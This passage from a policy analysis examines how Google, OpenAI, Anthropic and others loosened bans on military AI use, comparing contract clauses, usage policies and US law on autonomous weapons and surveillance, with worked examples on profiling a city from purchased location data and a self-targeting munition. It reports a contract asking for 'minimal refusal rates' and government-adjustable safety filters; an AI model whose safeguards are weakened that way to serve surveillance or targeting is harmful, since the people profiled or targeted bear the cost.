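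Google's withdrawal from the $100 million drone-swarm contest is harder to interpret. Entrants were to build software that turned a spoken word such as "left" into digital instructions for the drones. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing" when it left on February 11, 2026, but its internal records point to an ethics review, according to The Next Web and Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

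The two accounts could both be true, since a review might have raised objections that would have taken more staff to resolve than the contest was worth. But if ethics was the main reason, Google hid a principled reason behind a dull one, the reverse of what critics usually accuse companies of doing. Google may have done this to avoid annoying a customer with whom it hoped to sign a bigger deal, since Hegseth had attacked vendors' restrictions a month earlier.

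By leaving the contest, Google gave up only a chance at some of the $100 million in prize money, and even the full amount would have been under 0.03% of Alphabet's annual revenue. Staying might have provoked another employee revolt. The withdrawal is therefore only weak evidence that Google puts principle above money, but it is better evidence that someone at Google still distinguished between supplying a general model and building a weapon, a year after the company had deleted its ban on weapons.

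### Other explanations for the changes

If executives loosened their rules because they sincerely believed that democracies must lead, we would expect them to have made the argument when it earned them nothing and to have accepted losses for it. Amodei fits this fairly well. Altman's record is mixed, because he was warning about China in 2017, long before OpenAI had a product to sell to the military, but was reportedly asking the government for billions of dollars at the time. OpenAI and Google also stated this belief in almost the same words but treated their bans on weapons very differently, which sincere belief can't explain.

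Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 may have changed how technology executives saw military work. Amodei has cited Ukraine's use of partly autonomous weapons as vital to the defense of democracy. But OpenAI still banned military uses in 2023, more than a year into the war, and Google kept its promises for almost three years after the invasion. Google's executives then wrote about global competition and named no authoritarian state. The war could have changed minds slowly, or made employees less likely to object, but it can't by itself explain when the companies changed their policies.

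If competition between laboratories is driving the changes, companies should loosen their rules at around the same time and copy one another's terms, and the record fits this well. All four loosened their rules within 13 months. OpenAI announced its classified deal within hours of the ban on Claude, and Google and xAI also accepted broad terms. The Pentagon encourages the rivalry. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, called avoiding dependence on a single vendor a priority, according to Tom's Hardware. In June the department announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (Fortune, 2026).

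Companies can also loosen restrictions at around the same time because they are responding to the same event. For OpenAI and Meta, that event may have been the White House memorandum of October 2024. The Reuters report on Llama gave Meta another reason, though Meta must have begun talking to more than a dozen agencies and contractors well before the report appeared.

Political pressure explains the events of 2026 better than those of 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta loosened their rules under President Biden, whose administration did not demand lawful-use clauses. Google deleted its bans two weeks after Trump took office, which fits an attempt to please the new administration but could be a coincidence. After Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026, the companies that signed contracts accepted versions of the wording he wanted. A desire to lead in AI or to earn a few hundred million dollars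 would not have produced such similar wording.

But signing may not have been enough to stay in the government's favor. The US District Court for the Northern District of California concluded from the government's own filings that Anthropic could not have escaped the measures just by accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27. It found that the company's public criticism had provoked them. The appeals court in Washington later upheld the designation, so judges disagree about whether the measures were lawful. A cautious executive could still conclude that it is safer to object quietly, as Google did when it left the drone contest.

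The evidence suggests that direct revenue from the early contracts is unlikely to have been the main motive for any of the four companies. Hopes of a much larger defense market and fear of leaving it to competitors are more plausible motives. Both are compatible with a sincere belief that democracies should lead. Government pressure was probably decisive for the broad terms of 2026. Anthropic's refusal is the hardest fact to explain in purely commercial terms.

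### What motive can and can't tell us

The democratic-leadership argument could be true even if Amodei made it for commercial reasons. He could sincerely believe it and still be wrong about how quickly a lead in AI becomes a military advantage.

A company's motive matters more when outsiders can't verify what it says. Anthropic knows more than outsiders do about how Claude fails, for example, and only Google knows why it left the drone contest. Readers can reasonably trust such statements less when they suit the company's finances, and more when making them hurts the company.

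Motive also helps predict what a developer will do next. A company that keeps a limit because dropping it would lose staff or customers will probably drop it if the Pentagon offers enough. With $100 million a year on offer, few developers have had to decide how much would be enough, but a share of a $54.6 billion budget would be harder to turn down.

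## Do legality and human-rights standards restrain as much as listed bans?

A company's motives matter less if its rules bar certain work regardless of what its executives want. Google's 2018 principles tried to do this with listed bans covering weapons and surveillance. Since February 2025 Google has relied on a legality and human-rights standard instead. In April 2026 it signed a Pentagon contract with a looser test that allows any lawful use.

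Defenders of the change can argue that the law already forbids the worst uses of AI, so a company that promises to respect the law weakens its restrictions only slightly by deleting its list of banned uses. How much they weaken depends on what the law forbids and who interprets it.

### Rules, standards and the cost of each

Legal scholars call a speed limit of 55 miles an hour a rule and a law against driving at an excessive speed a standard. Kaplow (1992) argued in *Rules Versus Standards* that the two differ in when the law gets its content. Legislators settle the content of a rule before anyone drives, while a judge applying a standard decides afterward what speed was excessive on that road in that weather.

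Writing a rule usually takes more work than writing a standard, because someone has to study the problem in advance. Applying a standard takes more work, since people have to guess what a judge will think and the judge has to decide case by case. If a rule takes *R* units of work to write and *r* each time someone applies it, and a standard takes *S* and *s*, the rule takes less work overall once there are more than (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*) cases.

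Suppose a developer needs 40 working days to draft a precise ban on weapons work, but only 2 days to adopt a general standard. Checking a project takes half a day under the ban and two and a half days under the standard. The ban saves two days per project, so it makes up for the extra 38 days of drafting after 19 projects. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company that reviews a few unusual defense contracts a year might reasonably prefer a standard. But the same company can't hold an ethics review for every question soldiers ask its model.

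Kaplow also found that people are more likely to follow a rule than a standard, because they can more easily learn beforehand what it requires. He treated the level of detail as a separate choice from the one between rules and standards. A rule can be one number or many pages of exceptions, so an objection to a crude list isn't necessarily an objection to all lists.

This analysis assumes that a court or agency eventually decides what the standard means. No one outside Google does that for Google's published principles, and under a lawful-use clause, the Pentagon's own lawyers interpret the law from day to day. Google and the Pentagon each have a stake in the interpretation, and a vague standard gives them more room to choose a convenient one.

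### Google's wording in 2018 and 2025

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Will not design or deploy weapons or other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or "directly facilitate" injury | No mention |
| Surveillance | Will not design or deploy technology that gathers or uses information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No mention |
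| Harm | Where there is a material risk, will proceed "only where we believe" benefits substantially outweigh risks | Will assess whether benefits substantially outweigh potential risks |
| International law and human rights | Will not design or deploy technology "whose purpose contravenes" widely accepted principles | Will focus on work that is consistent with widely accepted principles |

Google's old ban on weapons was ambiguous. Fortune (2018) took "principal purpose" to qualify "weapons", so that Google would avoid only weapons meant mainly to injure people, and objected that nobody could tell which ones those were. On that reading, Google could have helped to build a drone that shoots down incoming shells. But in the post that set out the ban, Google also wrote, without qualification, that it was "not developing AI for use in weapons". On either reading, the ban covered software that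 picks out people for a missile to hit and left out most logistics. It was unclear whether the ban covered the analysis of drone footage.

Under the 2025 text, a weapons project has to pass only the general tests, and one of those has also changed. In 2018 Google promised not to proceed with risky work unless it believed the benefits were much greater than the risks. Google now promises to assess whether they are, but no longer commits to stopping if they are not. A reader acting in good faith will still assume that it would stop.

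Google's 2018 ban on surveillance already relied partly on a standard, because it referred to "internationally accepted norms" that Google never specified. Fortune pointed out that the United States was rewriting many norms at the time. Human Rights Watch (2025) described the old promise as covering AI whose primary purpose is surveillance, which is broader than what Google had written. Still, the ban usefully applied to companies that "use" information as well as those that gather it, so a developer couldn't excuse itself by saying someone else had collected the data.

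On international law, the 2025 text is broader than the earlier one in one respect. It clearly covers products with an innocent purpose but unlawful effects, while the earlier text may not. But a promise to "focus on" acceptable work is weaker than a promise not to do unacceptable work.

Google's principles page adds a clause, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), on human oversight and due diligence meant to align the company's work with "user goals", social responsibility and human rights. Google doesn't rank these aims, and if the user is an intelligence agency, its goals may themselves threaten someone's rights. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless".

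Google applied both texts itself. Its undated page *AI Governance reviews and operations* describes a central team that reviews new AI before launch, with help from company specialists in human rights, privacy and other fields. Such a team can make a general standard effective. The ethics review that preceded Google's exit from the drone-swarm contest came about a year after the company deleted its ban on weapons. If the review was the real reason for leaving, a general standard ended Google's part in a weapons project. This is the best evidence that Google's new principles restrain anything, though outsiders can't tell which principle the reviewers relied on, or whether the reviewers would reach the same conclusion about a more valuable contract.

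### International law is a different test from "any lawful use"

A government can follow its own law and still violate international law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty the United States ratified in 1992, protects people from "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with their privacy. The UN committee that monitors the treaty concluded in 1988 that interference can be arbitrary even if national law provides for it. Americans generally can't enforce the treaty in their own courts, because the Senate attached a declaration to that effect. An agency might win every domestic lawsuit over a program that the UN committee would condemn. A lawful-use clause wouldn't give a company a reason to refuse work on that program, but a promise to respect international law and human rights would.

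The other difference is that human-rights standards place duties on companies. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, ask a company to respect human rights over and above what national law requires. They are not binding, but they give "due diligence" a fairly definite meaning:

1. Assess how the company's work could harm people's rights, including through what its customers do with its products.
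2. Act on the findings.
3. Track whether the response worked.
4. Tell the public how the company is dealing with the harm.

If a customer causes the harm, the company should use whatever influence it has over the customer to stop the harm. If it has too little influence and can't get more, it should consider ending the relationship.

So NYU Stern's verdict is too harsh if Google means "due diligence" in this sense. Due diligence is hard to do for a military customer, though developers do get some information. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on more than 400 pages obtained through a lawsuit, shows that the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI allowed it to brief the companies on operational missions and threats. In return, the companies would forecast risks from their own models. Google would also run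 seminars for the military on responsible AI.

Such briefings help with the first step, but a developer doesn't learn from them what its model did on a particular day. The Intercept reports that after an American airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren at the start of the Iran war, Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike, and he said he didn't know. A company that doesn't know how its tools were used can't track harm, the third step, and has little to report for the fourth. Under the Guiding Principles, it should then ask for more information or reconsider the contract.

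A lawful-use clause contains no such duties and forbids only what the law already forbids. If the government breaks the law, the developer can at most complain that the government has also broken the contract, and only if the developer finds out.

### What the law forbids: autonomous weapons

Treaties ban some weapons outright, including chemical weapons and lasers designed to blind. For other weapons, the law of armed conflict sets general standards. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. No treaty specifically bans weapons that select their own targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that campaigners are calling for such weapons to be regulated internationally or banned.

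A promise to follow "widely accepted" principles therefore only partly restrains a developer of autonomous weapons. It rules out a drone that can't tell a tank from a school bus, but not one that reliably finds tanks and attacks them without human approval. Google's 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons ruled out both.

A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to have new weapons legally reviewed before using them. The United States never joined it, but the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own policy. A review establishes whether a weapon *can* be used lawfully, and commanders remain responsible for each attack. That division of labor is harder to maintain for software that its developer updates every few months.

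American policy is more specific about autonomy. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, updated in January 2023, requires realistic testing and a design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment". Senior officials must approve most weapons that select their own targets, both before development and again before troops receive them. Some defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), commanders and operators must also follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and their rules of engagement.

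These are procedures for building autonomous weapons with care. When the Pentagon published *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), an official told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. The directive applies only to the Pentagon's own organizations, so it does not cover the CIA, the border patrol or city police forces.

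Because the directive is policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress. The update that President Trump ordered in June 2026 was due by September 3, and yearly reviews will follow, which CSIS notes is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. On July 24, Just Security described the update as still pending and urged the Pentagon to tighten its definitions rather than start over. The military is also organizing around these weapons. Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

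Congress could replace the phrase about human judgment with a rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, has proposed a "five-second rule" for AI weapons. It argues that an operator with less than a few seconds to think may end up "rubber-stamping" the machine's choice, as Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports.

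Like other rules, this proposal is easy to check but doesn't suit every case. An inspector could see from a log whether someone waited five seconds, but nobody can check a standard like "appropriate" that way. A ship's crew may have less than five seconds to stop an incoming missile, so a sensible law would exempt them. An officer choosing a target in a crowded city would need far longer, but might still satisfy the law by waiting five seconds and pressing a button.

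### What the law forbids: surveillance

American surveillance law depends heavily on how the government gets its information. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), by the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, describes the law as of March 2026. Both groups were supporting Anthropic in court, so they emphasize gaps in the law, but much of their evidence comes from the government's own memos and letters.

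The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches and often requires a warrant. In the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that the amendment didn't protect some records that people had shared with a bank or a telephone company. The court narrowed that exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), ruling that police needed a warrant to demand seven days of a phone's location history. The majority worried about how cheaply the government could reconstruct anyone's past movements.

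That concern applies equally to data the government buys. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) has called *Carpenter* a "narrow" decision that doesn't address purchases. The office that coordinates the intelligence agencies has suggested other reasons the decision might not apply, including that the company selling the data can consent to the sale by itself.

Statutes have the same gap. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires an agency to have a warrant, court order or subpoena when it demands certain data from a communications provider, but data brokers aren't communications providers. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) regulates several kinds of spying but doesn't explicitly cover data purchases, and the Pentagon maintains that the act doesn't apply to them.

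Section 702 of FISA lets agencies intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant for each target. The ACLU and CDT say agencies use it to target nearly 300,000 people and organizations and collect hundreds of millions of communications a year. These include messages from Americans in touch with the targets. The government keeps those messages for years, and analysts can search them without a warrant.

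Executive Order 12333 governs much overseas surveillance, without statutory or court supervision. Agencies also collect Americans' data overseas, because it often travels through other countries. In 2013, news organizations reported that the National Security Agency was gathering nearly five billion cellphone location records a day under such programs.

Internal policies fill some of the gaps. A 2016 Pentagon manual allows intelligence staff to deliberately collect "publicly available" information about Americans, including information that anyone can buy, if they reasonably believe they need it for their work. A 2024 framework directs intelligence agencies to limit sensitive personal data as far as is feasible and consistent with their mission. Both are standards that the agencies apply to themselves.

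The greater problem for the public may be that officials can decide in secret what "lawful" means. After the September 11 attacks, Congress allowed the government to demand business records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. Officials secretly decided that nearly all domestic phone records were relevant, and collected them on that basis for almost a decade. In those years, a lawful-use clause would have let an AI developer help analyze the records.

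Courts can correct such readings only if a case reaches them, and people rarely learn that an agency has watched them. If they do sue, the government argues that they can't prove they were watched, or that a trial would expose state secrets. Kaplow describes judges filling in a standard after the fact, but they may never hear these cases.

### Google's classified agreement of April 2026

The Information reported on April 28, 2026 that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. Google has not published the agreement, so its terms are known only from press accounts, most of which rely on that report. Axios confirmed with its own source that the agreement covers "all lawful use".

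One of the first accounts, The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, reported that the contract did not exclude surveillance or autonomous weapons, but warned that this description came from one anonymous source. Fuller accounts later quoted a clause on both uses. According to PYMNTS, the parties agree that Google's system isn't meant for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and "should not be used for" either without "appropriate human oversight and control".

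Read literally, the clause's reference to "target selection" covers software that picks targets for people to approve, which Anthropic's two limits don't cover. But the clause says "should not", which often expresses only an expectation. Contract lawyers normally write "shall not" to impose a duty. The clause's last words also seem to apply to both surveillance and weapons. If so, the parties have agreed that mass surveillance of Americans is acceptable with enough human oversight, without specifying how much is enough.

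9to5Google reported that other terms give Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and require it to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026) describes the limits as recommendations that the government doesn't have to follow.

Adjustable filters address the fair complaint that an officer in combat can't work with a model that refuses unpredictably. But they also remove the one safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. OpenAI, by contrast, says it retains "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios.

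Google told reporters that it remained committed to a "consensus" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Based on the reported wording, Turner is probably right about the clause on surveillance and weapons. The contract does contain a legal restriction, the word "lawful", but it only excludes uses that are already illegal.

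The unpublished text could still contain more. OpenAI's contract amendment of February 27 has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The Intercept found no such section in the Google documents it received, but the government hadn't yet released Google's classified agreement, which could contain one.

The agreement also leaves Google with two tests that can conflict. Its public principles still refer to international law and human rights, while its contract lets the Pentagon do anything lawful. If a use is lawful in the United States but violates human rights, it goes against Google's principles, but the contract gives the company no way to stop it. A heading in Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July 2026, describes Demis Hassabis insisting after the deal that the principles "haven't changed". That can be literally true, but the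 principles don't restrain Google's largest military customer much once the company has given up its power to enforce them on that customer.

### An example: profiles from purchased location data

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence agency buys location data for the 400,000 phones in an American city and asks a language model to build a profile of each owner. Agencies or brokers already do something close to each step.

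The broker's records show where each phone has been, without names. The model infers a home from where the phone is at night and a workplace from where it is during the day, then finds a name in property records. It adds public social media posts and web browsing data, which several Pentagon agencies have also bought. The profile lists the owner's employer, church, doctors and friends. If an analyst needed two hours for each person, profiling the whole city would take 800,000 hours, or about 400 years of full-time work.

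In January 2021 the DIA acknowledged that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. It kept the data in a separate database that staff could search with internal approval. The ACLU and CDT also describe military purchases from X-Mode, a broker that collected locations through a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps.

| Wording | May the agency build the profiles? | Who decides? |
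|---|---|---|
| Google's 2018 ban on surveillance | Probably not | Google |
| Google's 2025 principles | Doubtful | Google |
| UN Guiding Principles | They don't bind the agency, but Google should assess the harm, press for changes and consider leaving | Google, which should explain its decision publicly |
| Google's 2026 agreement, as reported | Yes, if lawful; the agency is expected to provide human oversight | The Pentagon |
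| "Any lawful use" alone | Yes, on the government's reading of the law | The Pentagon's lawyers, unless a court intervenes |
| A ban on profiling residents from bulk commercial data | No | Anyone who can read the ban, if the facts are known |

Under the 2018 list, the agency would be using information for surveillance, so the dispute would be over whether this violated accepted norms. Google could point to the treaty protection against arbitrary interference, since the agency suspects almost none of the 400,000 people of anything and no judge has approved the search. A defender of the program could reply that a norm isn't "accepted" if governments routinely buy such data. Google would have the better argument, but the list alone wouldn't settle the dispute.

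The 2025 principles lead to nearly the same argument about human rights, but Google can also weigh the agency's goals, and an employee who objects can't quote a promise about surveillance. Under the 2026 agreement, the debate would be over whether an analyst's review of a sample of profiles is "appropriate" oversight. That review might catch mistaken identities, but it wouldn't give the residents any privacy.

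A court might still decide that the program is unlawful. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against Baltimore's use of planes to record people's movements across the city, partly because a few points of location history are usually enough to identify someone. That reasoning would apply well to the profiles. But the Pentagon's spokesman had called mass surveillance of Americans illegal while a Pentagon agency held that buying their location data needed no warrant. Until a court rules, the agency's lawyers decide what it treats as lawful.

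Small changes to the example show how hard it is to write a good ban. A ban on analyzing purchased location data would stop the agency from just counting phones on each road to plan a hurricane evacuation, even though hardly anyone would object to the count. A narrower ban on profiling individuals would allow the count, but it might still be too broad if the agency wanted to profile one suspected spy with a judge's approval, unless the ban covered only bulk data or made an exception for warrants.

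### Testing the case for standards

Those variations support the best argument for standards, which is that people who write lists can't foresee every use. Google wrote its list in 2018, before language models could turn millions of location records into profiles of people's lives. A ban that named only the surveillance technology of the day, such as facial recognition, would not have covered those profiles. The 2018 text covered them because it referred vaguely to norms.

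Standards can also cover harms that a list of weapons omits. Suppose an army wants a model to write code that shuts down a city's water supply. The code's "principal purpose" is to disable pumps, so a ban on technology meant to injure people might not cover it. The law of armed conflict protects civilian water supplies whatever the attacker uses, so a developer that took international law seriously would refuse the work even if its list didn't prohibit it.

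The objection that lists age badly is weaker. "Weapons" and "surveillance" mean much the same as they did in 2018. It has become harder to decide whether a company "deploys" AI in a weapon when it sells a general model that the customer then connects to one, but Google could have clarified that. Standards age too, often less visibly. Readers noticed within hours when Google deleted its bans, but the public took years to learn how officials had interpreted the word "relevant".

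Listed bans can block harmless work, and OpenAI's old ban on anything military probably did. Google's 2018 text mostly avoided this problem by expressly allowing many kinds of military work, and it didn't stop Google from winning its share of the Pentagon's cloud contract. Kaplow's point about detail is useful here, because a developer can add exceptions for harmless cases, though they make the text longer.

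None of these arguments requires choosing between listed bans and general tests. Google's 2018 principles contained two of each, so the tests could cover what the bans missed. Drafters can't foresee every use, which is a good reason to keep general tests, and experience may be a reason to redraft the bans. Google instead deleted the bans, then accepted a contract under which its remaining tests don't bind the customer.

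## What the remaining limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance cover

According to Urwin's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* (2026), Google deleted its bans on weapons and surveillance but still says it opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (February 2026), OpenAI claimed the same two red lines as Anthropic and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

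The three companies' written limits differ a good deal, especially on weapons, which may help explain why the Pentagon signed with two of them and blacklisted the third.

### The texts as of December 2026

For xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, the table covers only their agreements with the Pentagon and leaves out their general terms for ordinary customers.

| Developer | Document and date | Autonomous weapons | Mass surveillance | Does it bind government customers? |
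|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Usage policy for the Pentagon, as of January 2026 | Bans "lethal autonomous warfare" | Bans "mass surveillance of Americans" | Yes, by contract, where the Pentagon still uses Claude |
| Anthropic | General usage policy, effective November 12, 2026 | Bans developing weapons and operating weapons software, including targeting | Bans tracking any person without consent | By default, but a government contract can change it |
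| OpenAI | Pentagon agreement, February 27, 2026, amended March 2 | Bans independently directing them where law or policy "requires human control" | Bans intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals" | Yes |
| OpenAI | National security principles, July 8, 2026 | Oppose systems that engage targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization" and human-set limits | Oppose "unauthorized or unconstrained" domestic monitoring, among other uses | Not directly; they guide what OpenAI agrees to support |
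| OpenAI | Usage policies, effective November 20, 2026 | Ban developing, procuring or using weapons | Ban mass domestic surveillance | By default, but OpenAI can approve exceptions |
| Google | Classified agreement, April 2026, as reported | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight and control | Same wording, for domestic mass surveillance | Apparently an expectation, not a duty |
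| Google | AI Principles, February 2025 | No mention | No mention | No |
| xAI | Pentagon agreement, announced May 1, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft | Pentagon agreement, announced May 1, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amazon | Pentagon agreement, announced May 1, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta | Exception to the Llama license for US agencies, November 4, 2024 | Waives the ban on military use; other terms unknown | Waives the ban on espionage; other terms unknown | Unknown |

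The May agreements let eight companies deploy AI on classified networks for what the Pentagon called "lawful operational use" (quoted in the South China Morning Post). Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to Pete Hegseth on July 6 that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing else about the terms, and asked him for the full text by July 20. She also asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, and whether any had received narrower language that the Pentagon had refused to offer Anthropic. The undisclosed terms may still include limits. One of the companies said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, the Altoona Mirror (2026) reported.

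Anthropic's general policy is much stricter than the terms it offered the Pentagon. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, based partly on misuse the company had seen in weapons development and surveillance. The policy bans mounting weapons on drones and monitoring anyone's movements, communications or associations without consent. Even an ordinary delivery drone flying where people may be present must have a qualified person who can watch it and stop it at any time.

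A government contract can replace all of these limits, and Anthropic has widened its exceptions. Around the time Meta opened Llama to the military in late 2024, *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* noted that Anthropic still prohibited using Claude to launch cyberattacks. By January 2026, its policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations.

Anthropic's two remaining bans are harder to interpret than OpenAI's terms because their exact contract language is not public. The US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes a declaration that the policy "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", but does not define either phrase. OpenAI has published several clauses of its agreement, which makes their weaknesses easier to find.

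### What OpenAI's principles rule out

OpenAI's principles are the most detailed text in the table. David Kris, an outside national security expert, helped the company to write them, and they apply to its existing Pentagon work, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). They list four kinds of use that OpenAI will not support:

- Mass domestic surveillance.
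- High-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment and accountability. For example, a model may not determine on its own that someone meets the legal standard for arrest.
- The use of force without appropriate human judgment and accountability.
- Evading the law or oversight. This includes facilitating war crimes and getting around elections, audits or required approvals.

OpenAI's list of limits is provisional, based on its "current understanding" of the technology's capabilities, risks and safeguards. It expects its decisions on particular projects to set precedents for later ones. It promises to share those precedents "with the company", subject to legal and security obligations, but does not promise to publish them. Outsiders may therefore know how a limit is worded but not how OpenAI applies it.

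OpenAI explains "appropriate human judgment" on the use of force more fully than the familiar phrase in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does. Such judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", but people must make informed decisions about the conditions under which a system operates, including the type of target, the area, the length of time and any other constraints.

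This is sensible for a crew under missile attack, who can't approve each shot. But a "discrete system action" could be a small change of course, which an officer needn't approve, or the killing of a person, and the principles don't distinguish between them. Most Americans polled by Morning Consult wanted a human to make the decision to attack.

OpenAI also requires human judgment to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". It warns that reviewers may defer to a system, lack the time to assess its output or be unable to intervene. None of the other texts in the table addresses this problem as directly. However, OpenAI does not specify how much time, information or training an officer needs for a decision to count as meaningful.

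The definition of surveillance is stranger. OpenAI opposes four domestic uses of AI under this heading:

- "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring
- inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people and using those traits to disadvantage them
- retaliating against people for lawfully exercising their rights
- fabricating, manipulating or falsely substantiating evidence

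None of the four items refers to how many people are involved. Under a literal reading, fabricating evidence against one person counts as mass surveillance, but a program that watches everyone may not if officials have authorized and constrained it. The second item covers inferring people's religion or politics only if the government then uses the result against them. It would not cover Dario Amodei's example of a government that works out the loyalties of most citizens until officials acted on what they had learned.

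### How the principles compare with the Pentagon agreement

In February, OpenAI summarized its limit on weapons as "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". The clause it published is much narrower, forbidding use of the system to "independently direct" autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's directive does not clearly require human control over each strike, and Warren notes that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The clause therefore probably forbids nothing that other rules allow.

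The limit on high-stakes decisions has the same weakness, since the contract covers only decisions that already require human approval "under the same authorities". The July principles are stronger on this point because they oppose automated decisions about a person's liberty or safety whether or not another rule requires human approval.

OpenAI relies heavily on a technical restriction to make up for the weak clause on weapons. It supplies its models only through the cloud, so they can't run on a weapon, and it maintains that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on board. This is true of a drone that has to keep working after an enemy jams its radio. But a weapon with a working link could send video to a server and receive a target in return. A delay of several seconds would matter little if the target were a parked rocket launcher. A model in the cloud could also write recognition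 software that later runs on the weapon without the model, and the published clause covers directing weapons, not developing them.

OpenAI also says the agreement refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so that later changes to them would not loosen its limits. The published wording supports this only in part. A sentence about testing gives the date of the autonomous weapons directive, January 25, 2023, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, and the one about intelligence refers to "applicable" directives. The government could argue that these two phrases mean whatever policy is in force at the time. The unpublished parts of the contract may settle this.

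The agreement's limits on surveillance improved considerably within three days. The original clause forbade only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Under the language added on March 2, which Axios reporters saw for *Scoop* (2026), the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The addition also prohibits deliberately tracking or monitoring them with data the government has bought.

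The new wording is a real gain, and in one respect it is broader than Anthropic's ban. It omits the word "mass", so on its face it protects even a single American from deliberate monitoring. It also covers the purchased location records that worried Amodei. OpenAI's July principles don't mention purchased data.

The March language bars an agency from profiling a city's residents using purchased location data, at least if the residents are US persons. The July principles might allow it if the agency's lawyers have authorized the program and staff need approval to search the database. OpenAI says its contractual restrictions are consistent with the principles. That can be true if the principles are a minimum and contracts can be stricter. But a future customer whose contract is based only on the principles could have more freedom than the Pentagon has now.

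The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. For now, that keeps the models away from the agencies with the most to gain from surveillance. OpenAI describes this assurance separately from the new clauses it quotes, so it is unclear whether the assurance is in the contract.

The rest of the agreement is even less clear. The government gave The Intercept a contract document that called for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". In February, OpenAI had written that it was unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work. An OpenAI spokesman said the document was an earlier Pentagon draft and that the company had rejected the phrase. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract but withdrew the confirmation hours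 later, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

OpenAI's account is plausible, and the Pentagon also denied that the phrase appears in any active contract. But the government blacked out the corresponding section of the agreement signed on February 27, so the public cannot read what replaced it.

### A munition that chooses its own targets

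Suppose a commander wants to destroy mobile rocket launchers hidden in a rural area. The commander launches 20 munitions, confines them to a 10-by-10-kilometer square for two hours, and permits them to attack only rocket launchers. A model classifies the vehicles in the munitions' video and directs the munitions to hit those it labels as launchers, without a person approving the individual strikes.

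The Pentagon would probably class this as an autonomous weapon. The commander chose a type of target, but not particular launchers or a specific group of them, and the machine selects and attacks the launchers itself.

| Text | Does it permit the munition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's directive | Yes | It allows such weapons after testing and, in most cases, senior review |
| OpenAI's July principles | Yes, subject to review | A person has set the target type, area and time |
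| OpenAI's Pentagon agreement | Unclear | Policy does not clearly require control over each strike; the model stays in the cloud |
| OpenAI's red line, as summarized in February | No | The model would direct an autonomous weapon |
| OpenAI's usage policies | No, unless OpenAI makes an exception | They ban the use of weapons |
| Anthropic's ban for the Pentagon | Probably not | Claude would choose whom to attack, but "lethal autonomous warfare" has no public definition |
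| Anthropic's general policy | No, unless a contract changes it | It bans software for targeting and engagement |
| Google's classified agreement, as reported | Unclear | The commander's limits might count as appropriate human oversight |
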